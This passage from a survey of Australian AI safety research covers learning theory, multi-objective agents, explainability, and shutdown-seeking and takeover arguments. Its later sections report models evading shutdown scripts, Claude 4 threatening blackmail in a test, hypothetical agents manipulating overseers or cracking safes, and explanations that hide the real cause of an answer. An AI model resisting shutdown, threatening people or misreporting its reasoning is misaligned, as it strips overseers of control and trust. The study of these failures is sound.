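| Regression model | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Improves on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones; λ falls |

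They found no significant change in the fifth stage of either network. Retraining from other random starting points gave similar stages. For the regression model they also tried standard measures of the loss's curvature, but these did not clearly show the boundaries between stages.

The evidence is good but limited. Hoogland and colleagues drew the stage boundaries before looking for changes and choosing which ones to measure, so a match was easier to find than if they had listed their predictions first. They present the work as two case studies and do not claim that changes in λ cause changes in behaviour. Strictly, λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but they estimated it throughout training. There is also no full explanation for the stages in which λ fell, since λ rises in the usual account of phase transitions.

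A large model's loss falls without obvious steps. Murfet's explanation is that the model learns many things at once, so it may be steadily memorising the names of American presidents while another skill has stalled. His group therefore developed a way to estimate λ for one component at a time, holding all other weights fixed. He also mentioned preliminary results on GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with well over a hundred million parameters, in which the stages looked broadly similar to those of the three-million-parameter network.

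### The mouse and the cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory from prediction to agents that learn from reward, replacing loss with regret in the formula. They proved that the trade-off between accuracy and complexity carries over under a condition met by environments where the outcomes of actions are not random.

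Their test was a game in which a mouse looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In 40 per cent of the training episodes the cheese lay in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. They trained 25 networks this way with different random starts, and estimated λ at several points during each of three phases:

- At first the mouse moved up or left at random, and λ averaged 28.
- It then headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. The average λ was 126.
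- Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was, and λ averaged 329.

Regret dropped sharply at each transition while λ rose. The estimates varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 85 in the last phase. Under some other training settings, the mouse skipped the middle phase.

If training had stopped in the middle phase, the mouse would have sought the corner when its designers wanted it to seek the cheese. Researchers call this alignment failure goal misgeneralisation. Elliott and colleagues argue that an agent partway through training may be following a different rule from the finished agent, and that this rule persists because it is simpler. The usual assumption is that the partly trained agent is a rough version of the finished one, and that more training will smooth it out.

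Under their inequality, a simpler policy can beat the intended one if its λ is lower by more than $n/\log n$ times its extra regret. With a million training episodes and extra regret of 0.01, the gap in λ would have to exceed about 720. More training raises that threshold, but a large enough gap can still exceed it. The welfare chatbot that approves whatever resembles past approvals would fit this pattern if detecting resemblance takes a simpler network than applying the eligibility rules.

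They also extend the argument to agents that seek power. Gathering resources helps with many tasks, so a network might represent one general habit of gathering them more simply than a separate plan for each task. The mouse experiment did not test this conjecture.

### Susceptibilities and the choice of training data

The newest work tries to influence what a network learns. Its main tool is the susceptibility, a term from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field. Here it describes how some behaviour of the network, φ, would respond if one training example counted for slightly more:

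$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell - L\right]$$

The covariance is computed over the same kind of random walk around the trained weights that yields λ. At each set of weights the walk visits, researchers record φ and the loss on the chosen example, ℓ, relative to the average loss, $L$. If φ tends to be high where the loss on that example is low, giving the example more weight in training should raise φ. Researchers can therefore predict the effect of a small change in the data without retraining the model.

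*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) defines a susceptibility for each word in context and each component of a language model. It notes that earlier work had established the method only in very small models. In *Patterning* (2026), George Wang and Murfet reversed the calculation. They chose the change they wanted in the network, calculated how much weight to give each training example, and retrained on the reweighted data.

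Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) then applied this to a practical problem in *Patterning in Practice*. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a network that scores responses in place of a human judge. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. The bias starts in the data, since people choose the longer of two responses 56 to 63 per cent of the time in public preference datasets, and training amplifies it. Wang and colleagues aimed to make a nine-billion-parameter model score better where style pointed to the wrong answer and worse where it pointed to the right one.

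Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on the hard cases and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent on the easy ones. The average across all difficulties barely changed. The gain on hard cases was about as large as the best published result from a rival method, though on a different model. The weights also worked on smaller and larger models of the same family without being recalculated, and partly on a model from another developer.

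These figures need some caution because Wang and colleagues computed the weights from losses on the same benchmark they used to report the gain. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. One version of the method also made the model worse at handling requests that look unsafe but that a chatbot should answer. The researchers traced this problem to a small class of training examples and confirmed the cause by removing those examples. For safety work, being able to trace a fault to its source may prove more useful than the improved score.

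### The case for alignment

Companies align their models largely by choosing what data to train them on, including human ratings of their answers. Murfet, drawing on the alignment researcher Nate Soares, argues that a model absorbs some patterns in its data more deeply than others. Arithmetic explains a very wide range of things, so a model that has learned it is unlikely to lose it. Good behaviour taught late in training may be absorbed much less deeply, so in unfamiliar conditions the model may keep its capabilities but stop behaving well.

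Developers might eventually use singular learning theory to identify which patterns are deep, but they would need measures of how well a learned structure survives a change in the data, which λ alone does not provide. Murfet told AXRP that this use of the theory was a motivating story without much support yet. At the close of the focus period he co-organised in Sydney in 2025, the mathematician Simon Pepin Lehalleur still treated the link between the structure of the data and the geometry of the loss as an open problem, according to the abstract on the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's website.

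Singular learning theory has complicated an older argument about dangerous AI systems. Several alignment researchers had assumed that training favours models with short descriptions, much as AIXI's weights favour short programs. Murfet showed in a simplified setting that Bayesian learning can favour a longer set of instructions over a shorter one if only the longer one still works after a few errors. He speculated that the same preference might lead a learning agent to make its surroundings safe for its own mistakes, which could include acting against people who interfere with it.

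### Doubts

Training differs from Bayesian learning because a training run follows a single path downhill from one starting point, while a Bayesian learner weighs every possible setting of the parameters at once. In 2023 Murfet's group showed that the two went through similar transitions in a small network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them. There is no proof that they do so in general, and Elliott and colleagues still called the relation an open challenge. Murfet thinks the theory is most likely to predict training correctly when two solutions lie close together and training could move towards either one next. If they are far apart, the solution reached depends on the whole route that training takes.

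Murfet expects the question of whether training is Bayesian to matter less as experiments accumulate, since λ describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights either way. This reasonably supports using λ as a measurement, but not the argument about misaligned policies, which requires the Bayesian preference to predict what training will find.

The estimates are also hard to check in large models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran an independent test at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They intervened directly in Pythia-1B, a public language model with about a billion parameters, to find the components it uses to match brackets. They then compared this circuit with the geometry of the loss for all 144 components at 154 points in training.

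The match was only partial. When a component's causal role changed, the Fisher trace, a standard measure of curvature, tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it was little use for understanding any single component. Ji and colleagues also criticised the usual random walk. With its normal settings, it moved each weight by several times the weight's own size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer stayed near the trained model. Pulling it back strongly enough to prevent this made the result reflect only the starting assumptions. They instead sampled only from the region where predictions stay the same. Their criticism is relevant to existing estimates for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. It does not invalidate the results on small transformers, where the stages matched separate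 measurements of behaviour.

A better theory of learning might also help companies build more powerful systems. Murfet argued in 2024 that more theory adds little to the danger if companies can reach dangerous capabilities by enlarging their existing models, but that his field might supply the missing insight if they need theory to get past some barrier. He thought that capabilities had so far advanced with almost no theory, while alignment would probably need it, and said he would reconsider if capabilities stalled. Patterning makes the worry more concrete, because Wang and colleagues say it applies to any bias that a benchmark can measure, and a developer could presumably aim it at coding skill just as easily.

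### Timaeus and the move out of the university

Murfet was an algebraic geometer before he worked on AI. When he first opened Watanabe's book on geometry and statistics, he thought its claims could not be true and put it away. He later missed Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's first email asking whether the theory could help with alignment, and eventually replied that it probably could not. He changed his mind as he came to believe that AI would keep improving with scale. He also found pure mathematics harder to justify if machines would soon do it for a few cents.

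In mid-2023 Murfet outlined a way to study networks as developmental biologists study embryos, by watching structure form in stages. Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and some of Murfet's students turned this into a research programme called developmental interpretability. Timaeus became its main home, and Murfet gave up a tenured post at Melbourne to go there in early 2025. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute still listed him under Melbourne that November, so he may have kept some connection with the university. He next joined the nonprofit Resolution, and he and Wang published the reward-model work under its name. Elliott, Urdshals and their co-author David Quarel are at Timaeus.

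The largest gathering of the field in Australia was the focus period "Mathematical Science of AI Safety", which Murfet, Wei and the Sydney mathematician Geordie Williamson ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. They wanted to give guiding questions to mathematicians who would like to contribute but did not know where to start. The speakers came from well beyond singular learning theory. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, described his team's attempts to understand how networks compute their answers, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser spoke on how to verify what a language model produces. Vanessa Kosoy gave a series of lectures on the theory of agents and ended with a talk arguing that alignment needs mathematical and philosophical rigour. Lau came from the UK AI Security Institute, where he has helped lead the learning-theory part of the British-led Alignment Project.

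Wei's own talk in Sydney was about transformers as tools for Bayesian statistics, a topic closer to her home discipline than to alignment. CSIRO has also put some money into the field. It supplied the computing for *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) and supported a doctoral student who worked on the paper.

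## Agents with several objectives, and explanation, at Federation, Deakin and Melbourne

Peter Vamplew of Federation University in Ballarat and Richard Dazeley of Deakin University in Geelong think that a single number, such as the total reward or average loss by which Hutter and Murfet judge a system, cannot represent human values. They work on multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a vector of rewards, one for each objective, and keeps them separate until it has to choose. At the University of Melbourne, Tim Miller studied how a system should explain its choices to people. The two lines of work are connected because an agent that keeps its objectives separate can also report which one it gave up.

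### Why one score can fail

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argued in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that an AI agent should hold a vector of utilities, instead of following the usual approach of combining every factor into one score and maximising its expected value. The agent should then choose with a non-linear rule, meaning one that does more than add up the entries with fixed weights. They started from the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI, which differ but all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict.

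Suppose a delivery robot has three policies, and its designers rate each for speed and care. The reckless policy is rated (10, 0), the timid one (0, 10) and the sensible one (4, 4). If speed has weight $w_1$ and care has weight $w_2$, the policies score $10w_1$, $10w_2$ and $4(w_1+w_2)$. The first two scores average $5(w_1+w_2)$, so at least one of them beats the sensible policy for any positive weights. A rule that first requires at least 3 for care and then maximises speed selects the sensible policy, because it excludes the reckless one and the sensible policy beats the timid one on speed by 4 to 0.

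The example rules out weighted sums but not every way of combining speed and care into a single score. A designer could cap the care rating at 3, multiply it by 100 and add the speed, and the three policies would then score 10, 300 and 304. This score depends on the totals for a whole trip, however, while an ordinary reinforcement learner adds up rewards step by step. A robot that tossed a coin between the reckless and timid policies would average (5, 5), which beats the sensible policy on both counts, but it would drive recklessly on half its trips, so the average would not reassure anyone who cares about each trip.

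### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, leading reinforcement learning researchers at DeepMind, published "Reward is enough". They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They gave the example of an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. They held that one reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, which a solution to the general problem would also cover.

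Twelve researchers, including Vamplew, Dazeley and their Federation colleague Cameron Foale, replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021). They reversed the point about generality, arguing that a single reward is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors cover single rewards but not the other way round. They granted that one reward could produce knowledge, imitation and the basic use of language, but doubted that it could account for subtler parts of social life, where a speaker may want to persuade someone and also keep that person's trust.

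Their best technical argument is that an agent that has learned about each objective separately can switch to a new balance almost at once when its users' priorities shift, whereas an agent that sees only a combined score has no information to guide that change. Their argument from biology is weaker. They point out that food is worth more to a hungry animal and drink to a thirsty one, so the brain has no fixed exchange rate between them. But a single reward can also depend on the animal's state, so Silver's side could accept all of that evidence.

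In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues compared the pebble collector to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of a machine that consumes the world to make paperclips. They found it worrying that a paper calling for the development of artificial general intelligence did not address this danger. They also conceded that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers however many objectives it had. Vamplew later explained in an online comment that he was not recommending reinforcement learning as the route to artificial general intelligence. He expected DeepMind and others to try it, and wanted them to use several objectives if they did.

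*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) worked out which conditions a set of preferences must meet before a single reward signal can express them. One condition, continuity, rules out treating any good as so important that no gain elsewhere could justify even a tiny chance of losing it. Giving safety absolute priority breaks this condition, but few people do so in practice, since anyone who drives to work accepts a small risk of death for convenience. Silver's side can therefore argue that a single reward could express many ordinary human preferences, at least in principle. The designer must still find the right reward, and Vamplew and colleagues argue persuasively that people find it easier to list what matters than to combine it correctly into one score at the first attempt.

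### Agents that limit side effects

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described the problem of side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its way. Because designers can't list every possible side effect in advance, Amodei and colleagues suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues made that penalty a separate objective.

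They gave every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which falls as the surroundings become more disturbed. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, its second reward is

$$r_A = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent might lose one point for opening a door and regain it by closing the door. Over a whole episode the intermediate gains and losses cancel, leaving only the difference between the state of the world at the start and at the end. The agent therefore cannot gain points by repeatedly making a mess and clearing it up.

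Their tests used a method from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems whose lead author was Jan Leike. The agent sees one reward for its task, and the experimenters keep a hidden score of how well it did what they actually wanted.

| Environment | Tempting behaviour | Hidden penalty | Better behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | Carry two bottles at once, with a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on each tile between the ends of the corridor | 50 for each bottle left on the floor | Carry one at a time |
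| Sokoban | Push a box into a corner, where it stays for good | 25 for each wall the box touches | Push it sideways, which takes longer but can be undone |
| Doors | Go straight through and leave the doors open (6 moves) | 10 for leaving a door open | Close them on the way (8 moves) |

A fourth environment, Unbreakable Bottles, lets the agent pick up what it has dropped. In Doors, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each move. It receives 42 points if it closes the doors and 44 if it leaves them open, but leaving them open limits its hidden score to at most 34. In Breakable Bottles, crossing the three tiles between the ends carries about a 27 per cent chance of a drop, while carrying the bottles one at a time takes eight extra moves.

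The most successful agent used the kind of rule that picks the sensible delivery policy. It first kept side effects within a threshold and then did its task as well as it could. After training, it behaved as well as possible in the standard versions of all four environments. During training, however, while the agent was still trying random actions, every route to the end of the task could carry too high a risk of damage, so it sometimes stopped doing anything useful. Vamplew and Foale's team also found that noise in the agent's estimates causes problems for rules of this kind, because when the estimate for an action is near the threshold, a tiny error can change the action from acceptable to forbidden.

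Ben Smith, one of the twelve who replied to Silver, worked on the problem with Pihlakas and Klassert at AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps newcomers start research projects. After nine months of work, they set out the case for giving agents several objectives in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important in AI Safety Research*. They then replaced the threshold with a smooth curve that penalises losses far more than it rewards gains. Under their preferred function, a gain of 3 on any objective counts as about 1.4 and a loss of 3 as about −19.

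The team ran each environment 100 times. In Breakable Bottles, the curve gave better results than the threshold during learning. The threshold agent stalled in some runs around the 2,000th episode and caught up around the 4,000th. After training, the two did equally well in three of the four environments, and the threshold agent did better in Sokoban. The team had expected the curve to cope better when they changed the scale of the side-effect reward, but it did better in only five of 16 such tests and worse in two. These results suggest that neither rule is best everywhere.

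These test environments are very small. *Breakable-Bottles*, a public version of the bottles problem that Klassert contributed to MO-Gymnasium, has 360 possible states. Deciding what counts as a disturbance is a larger difficulty. As Amodei and Olah pointed out, an agent penalised for change may also resist changes made by people or by nature. If it compares the world with its starting state, it might keep a door shut against somebody who wants to come in. A separate objective also doesn't solve the problem of a faulty sensor, because a corrupted reward makes its entry in the reward vector wrong, just as it would make a single total wrong.

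### The Australian Responsible Autonomous Agents Collective

Vamplew, Dazeley and Foale belong to the Australian Responsible Autonomous Agents Collective, a network of researchers, mostly at Federation and Deakin, interested in agents that people can understand and correct. Its members collaborate under that name without the formal structure of an ARC centre. Overseas partners bring much of the money. The acknowledgements in the reply to Silver list Flemish, American, Swedish and Irish funders but no Australian grant.

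Its work in 2025 returned to the weak point of the low-impact agents. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when chance affects the results of an agent's actions. Suppose a courier makes a journey in two legs. On each leg, going carefully always succeeds and going fast succeeds nine times in ten. Going fast saves six hours on the first leg and two on the second. The courier must succeed at least 88 per cent of the time and, subject to that, be as quick as possible.

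The best plan is to go fast on the first leg and carefully on the second, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time and saves six hours. A standard learner doesn't find this plan because its choice on the second leg depends only on what lies ahead. Going fast there has a 90 per cent chance of success, so it goes fast. Going fast on both legs would succeed only 81 per cent of the time, so it learns to go carefully on the first leg and saves two hours.

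Ding and colleagues tried several versions of the learning algorithm and several ways of redesigning the reward, and found that all of them had limits. Noisy estimates again caused much of the trouble. The result is awkward for the 2018 claim, because the difficulty arises from the non-linear rules that Vamplew and Dazeley had recommended.

### What people want from an explanation

Miller focused on the people who receive explanations. His paper "Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: Insights from the Social Sciences" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2019) reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He criticised most AI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

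Two of Miller's findings matter most for design. The first is that people ask for contrastive explanations, which say why one thing happened rather than another they had in mind. A refused claimant may ask why the welfare chatbot recommended refusal when her sister's claim went through, and a list of everything that affected the decision would not answer her. The second is that people pick one or two causes out of many, depending on what they find abnormal or within somebody's control. Miller added that explaining is a social act, so a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows.

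In 2020, Prashan Madumal, Miller and two Melbourne colleagues built a contrastive method for explaining the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents. Their system learned a causal model of which actions influenced which outcomes, and used it to explain why an agent had not done something else. They showed 120 people an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Those given the causal explanations predicted the agent's actions better than those given either of two other kinds of explanation.

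### Evidence for and against

By 2023 Miller had moved to the University of Queensland and come to doubt the standard approach, in which a system recommends an answer and then explains it. He argued in "Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!" that people tend to accept recommendations too readily or dismiss them, and that explanations do little to make them think. He proposed "evaluative AI", in which the person suggests hypotheses and the system gives evidence for and against each without choosing one.

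Thao Le, Miller and two colleagues put the proposal to the test in 2024 using an old statistical measure, the weight of evidence:

$$\text{weight} = \log\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{hypothesis true})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{hypothesis false})}$$

Suppose a doctor suspects a disease. A symptom that occurs in 60 per cent of patients with the disease and 20 per cent of others has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of the diagnosis. A test result that occurs in 10 per cent of patients with the disease and 40 per cent of others has a weight of about −1.4, which counts against it. The doctor sees both weights and decides for herself whether the patient has the disease.

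In their experiments, people who worked this way made more accurate decisions and relied less on the model than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation, but they were slightly more likely to disregard the model when it was right. The result supports Miller, within limits. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, and its evidence is only as good as the model that supplies it. Staff who handle hundreds of cases a day may also prefer a recommendation to the extra work.

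### Agents that explain their actions

Dazeley is interested in agents that act over time. In 2021 he and colleagues from Federation and elsewhere sorted explanations into levels. The lowest level explains a system's reaction to an input, such as a car braking because it detected an obstacle. The next level covers the agent's own goals and beliefs. The third covers its expectations about other agents, such as a belief that a pedestrian was about to cross, and the fourth covers its understanding of shared customs. They argued that most research had stayed at the lowest level, and that people would want to move between levels in conversation.

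Several objectives make the second level easier. An agent with one reward can report only what it perceived and that its action had the highest expected score. Vamplew and colleagues noted in their reply to Silver that an agent with separate objectives can state which trade-off it made and what would have happened under another. They wanted a review cycle in which an overseer reads these reports and, if the trade-off was wrong, picks another policy the agent has already learned, without retraining it. In their example of a hard case, a parrot is loose in an automated factory, and an agent that has never weighed an animal's safety against production should hand the decision to a person or shut down safely, if it has time.

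Hadassah Harland, a doctoral student at Deakin, and her colleagues built a small version of such a cycle in 2023. Their agent watched for signs that a person disliked a side effect, apologised by naming what it had done wrong, and changed its priorities. In simple simulations, it identified the fault almost perfectly in several settings and went on to avoid the side effects entirely in some. The person was also simulated, and the agent could read their displeasure, which made them easier to satisfy than a real person.

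### Language models

Developers already train language models on more than one objective. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Training used the safety score if a request looked risky or that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. This resembles the rule that chooses the sensible delivery policy, but Meta does not appear to have drawn on the Ballarat researchers' work.

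These researchers have borrowed more from work on language models than that work has borrowed from them. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Vamplew, Dazeley and others, presents the approach as a tool for pluralistic alignment, which means aligning AI with people who disagree with each other. It cites American work that trained a language model on separate scores for separate kinds of error. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024), led by Harland, proposes that a system adjust its balance of objectives to each user after training. It cites "rewarded soups", a French method that fine-tunes one copy of a model for each reward and then averages the copies' weights. Both papers are proposals, and the firm technical results from Ding and colleagues concern agents far smaller than any language model.

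Miller's ideas have widely influenced research on explanation, but no major developer is known to use evaluative AI to oversee its models. Language models can also produce a fluent contrastive explanation of anything, a problem his experiments did not address. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation may leave out the real cause of its answer. When the correct option in a prompt's worked examples was always "A", the models chose "A" more often on new questions and justified their answers without mentioning the pattern. An overseer who asked such a model for evidence on both sides would still need another way to check it, such as varying the prompt to see whether the answer changed.

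## Shutdown-seeking AI and takeover arguments at Australian Catholic University

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher then at Australian Catholic University (ACU), and Pamela Robinson, then a postdoctoral fellow in Lazar's MINT Lab at ANU, proposed an agent with a single final goal, its own shutdown. The agent would do useful work only because the work brought it closer to shutdown. Vamplew and Dazeley, by contrast, would give an agent several objectives because they doubt that one score can capture what people value.

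"Shutdown-Seeking AI" responds to instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to seek the same things, such as money, computing power and its own survival. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off first, so it has a reason to disable the switch. An agent that wants to be off has no such reason. Its designers would put a barrier between it and the off button, such as a digital safe that they promise to open once the agent has done enough work.

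### Why shutdown might be a good goal

Shutdown is easier to specify than human flourishing. A designer could define it as the agent's computing use falling below a set level, and train the agent by rewarding it for pressing a shutdown button. But the agent might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and disconnect it so it can keep pressing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure, in which an agent earns reward for steps towards shutdown and stays on to keep taking them. Goldstein and Robinson point to a possible remedy from Hutter's group, which had linked shutdown-seeking in AIXI-like agents to rewards that are always negative. Such an agent does best by shutting down, because that ends the negative rewards.

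An agent that has shut down also cannot go on checking whether it has achieved its goal or protecting the result. By contrast, an agent told to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep making and recounting them until it competes with people for resources. The argument is weaker before the shutdown, because an agent that wants to stay off for good has a reason to make sure nobody can restart it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that, for the agent, trying to disempower people would be riskier than pressing the shutdown button.

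They see the warning such an agent could give as its greatest advantage. If it becomes good enough at hacking to open the safe, it will use that skill to switch itself off, and its designers will learn of the skill without suffering an attack. But an agent that has secretly acquired some other goal could give no warning, behaving well in the laboratory and pursuing that goal after its release.

### When the agent would do its job

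Suppose a laboratory keeps an AI agent's shutdown button in a safe and promises to press it if the agent translates an archive. The agent cares only about the chance that it will be shut down. It estimates a 90% chance that it will finish the translation and a 90% chance that the laboratory will keep its promise. The laboratory will withdraw the offer if it catches the agent misbehaving.

| Course of action | Chance of shutdown |
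|---|---|
| Translate the archive | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| Try to crack the safe, with little skill at hacking | 1% |
| Try to crack the safe, with great skill | 95% |
| Threaten to leak private letters, when the laboratory's policy is to switch off any agent that makes threats | 95% |
| Make the same threat, when the policy is only to slow the agent down | 30% |

The agent translates if it has little skill at hacking, and opens the safe and switches itself off if it has great skill. An agent that could crack the safe 60 per cent of the time would still translate, so the laboratory would learn nothing about its hacking ability. The more the agent trusts the laboratory's offer, the later the laboratory is warned. Some delay is hard to avoid, because Goldstein and Robinson want useful work to be the easiest path to shutdown.

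### Harm as a way to the button

The threat to leak the letters illustrates the main objection, which Nate Soares and three co-authors raised in 2015. They warned that an agent that wants to be off will manipulate people into switching it off. A laboratory would normally switch off an AI that had become dangerous, but doing so here rewards the AI for being dangerous.

Goldstein and Robinson answer that people can learn from this kind of failure. If an agent meant to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures, its designers can switch it off and build the next version so that misbehaving is less rewarding than working. They suggest a "slow shutdown", which cuts the agent's computing power until it is barely running and cannot hasten its shutdown. In the example, this lowers the value of the threat from 95 to 30 per cent, and the agent goes back to translating. They also suggest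 using shutdown-seeking agents only to test the development process, and then deploying agents with other goals. That would avoid the manipulation, but the deployed agents would no longer give the warning.

The reply works well when the agent is only a nuisance, but is less convincing when it can do serious damage. If the laboratory ignores mild threats, the agent gains by making worse ones, and a slow shutdown is possible only while the laboratory still controls the agent's computers. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge in a footnote that an agent with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with many people, and that one that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the whole world. They allow that perhaps no barrier would work for a superintelligent agent, but doubt that anyone could easily prove it. The burden of proof for a safety measure should arguably fall on the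 people proposing it.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, took up the idea and asked what it would take to prove that it works. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines one sandbox inside another, with the button in the space between them. The inner wall is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous skill is enough to get through it. His informal proof needs four assumptions:

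- For every dangerous level of capability, some lower level is enough to reach the button.
- Developers build and fully test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That AI presses the button at once.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer differs most from Goldstein and Robinson on the last assumption. They see it as a strength that designers can adjust the barrier and start again. Conitzer warns that a company might keep strengthening the barrier until the AI did its job, ignoring the warning each time. He also describes a society that comes to depend on such an AI, which one day gets past the barrier and shuts itself down.

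Elliott Thornley wants an agent that doesn't care whether it is shut down. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) set the aim of an agent that shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, and otherwise works competently. He proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to interfere with the shutdown button. He and others have since trained simple agents to have no preference between long and short runs. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one even when the long run would achieve far more. Both designs therefore lose some usefulness, because Thornley's agent passes up chances to do more and Goldstein and Robinson's may spend its effort on the safe.

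### Goals in plain English

Goldstein's other main argument, made with Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University in the United States, is that the danger of losing control of AI is smaller than many researchers think. Their argument concerns language agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model to observe, remember and plan, and that store their goals and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where one agent decided to run in a local election and spent the day canvassing the other residents.

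Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that this design avoids much of the difficulty of alignment. The owner of the racing boat could tell it to win the race, and the language model would know that circling a lagoon is not winning. An agent trained by reward to open chests may start hoarding keys, but a language agent understands that spare keys are useless once every chest is open. People can also read its plans and stop it if the plans look dangerous.

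They estimated the effect using figures from the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who had split the risk into steps. Each probability assumes that someone builds artificial general intelligence and that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
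| They go on to disempower humanity permanently | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The large reduction cuts the total about 200-fold and the modest one about fivefold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate a reduction of roughly tenfold, and offer the calculations only as illustrations. The reductions in all three probabilities depend on the claim that the written goal governs what the agent does. If that claim is wrong, all three go back up.

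Their examples give some reason to doubt it. They describe InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot trained on human ratings, explaining how to steal without getting caught. Its trainers wanted helpful answers to harmless questions, but it seems to have learned to be helpful even when its answers could cause harm. The model that interprets an agent's written goal is also trained this way, so the reward problem may remain.

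### Agents that ignored their instructions

Tests since 2025 have challenged the claim. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues asked thirteen models to work through a list of maths problems, and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found ways to keep answering in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When instructed in the prompt to comply with the shutdown, o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs, GPT-5 in zero and Grok 4 in 72 per cent. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs when instructed to put shutdown ahead of every other instruction.

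Thorstad reads these results as weak evidence of danger because the models had been asked to finish a task and had no reason to think that stopping mattered, nothing harmful was at stake, and most of the resistance came from one model. He adds that researchers at Google DeepMind removed the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. On this reading, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were largely right that clear English can fix an agent's behaviour. But developers must then foresee which instructions will conflict, which is a new form of the old specification problem.

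Blackmail tests like the one Charlton cited are harder to explain as a misunderstanding. In the version Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to expose a supervisor's affair that it had discovered in fictional emails. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had suggested adding rules like "Do not harm humans", but Anthropic's researchers found that plain instructions against such conduct reduced it without stopping it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had also argued that the language model inside an agent would have little chance to pursue its own goals, because nobody would tell it that its answers were driving an agent. But the model in this test evidently treated its messages as actions with consequences. The Medicare breach at least shows that a language agent can also do damage outside a test.

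Kirk-Giannini restated the 2023 claim before these tests, in a reply to the philosopher Inchul Yum, who had argued that agents that are easier to align are also easier for criminals to use. *Is Alignment Unsafe?* grants that there may be a trade-off, but argues that Yum's list of harms omits the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent. Goldstein's later work is more pessimistic. He, Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne think there is a good chance that AI systems will compete with people for resources, and they set out four ways in which humanity might survive very powerful AI: science hits a barrier, governments ban the research, the systems' goals keep them from destroying us, or people can detect and disable the dangerous ones. Language agents would help with the last two if their written goals and plans can be trusted.

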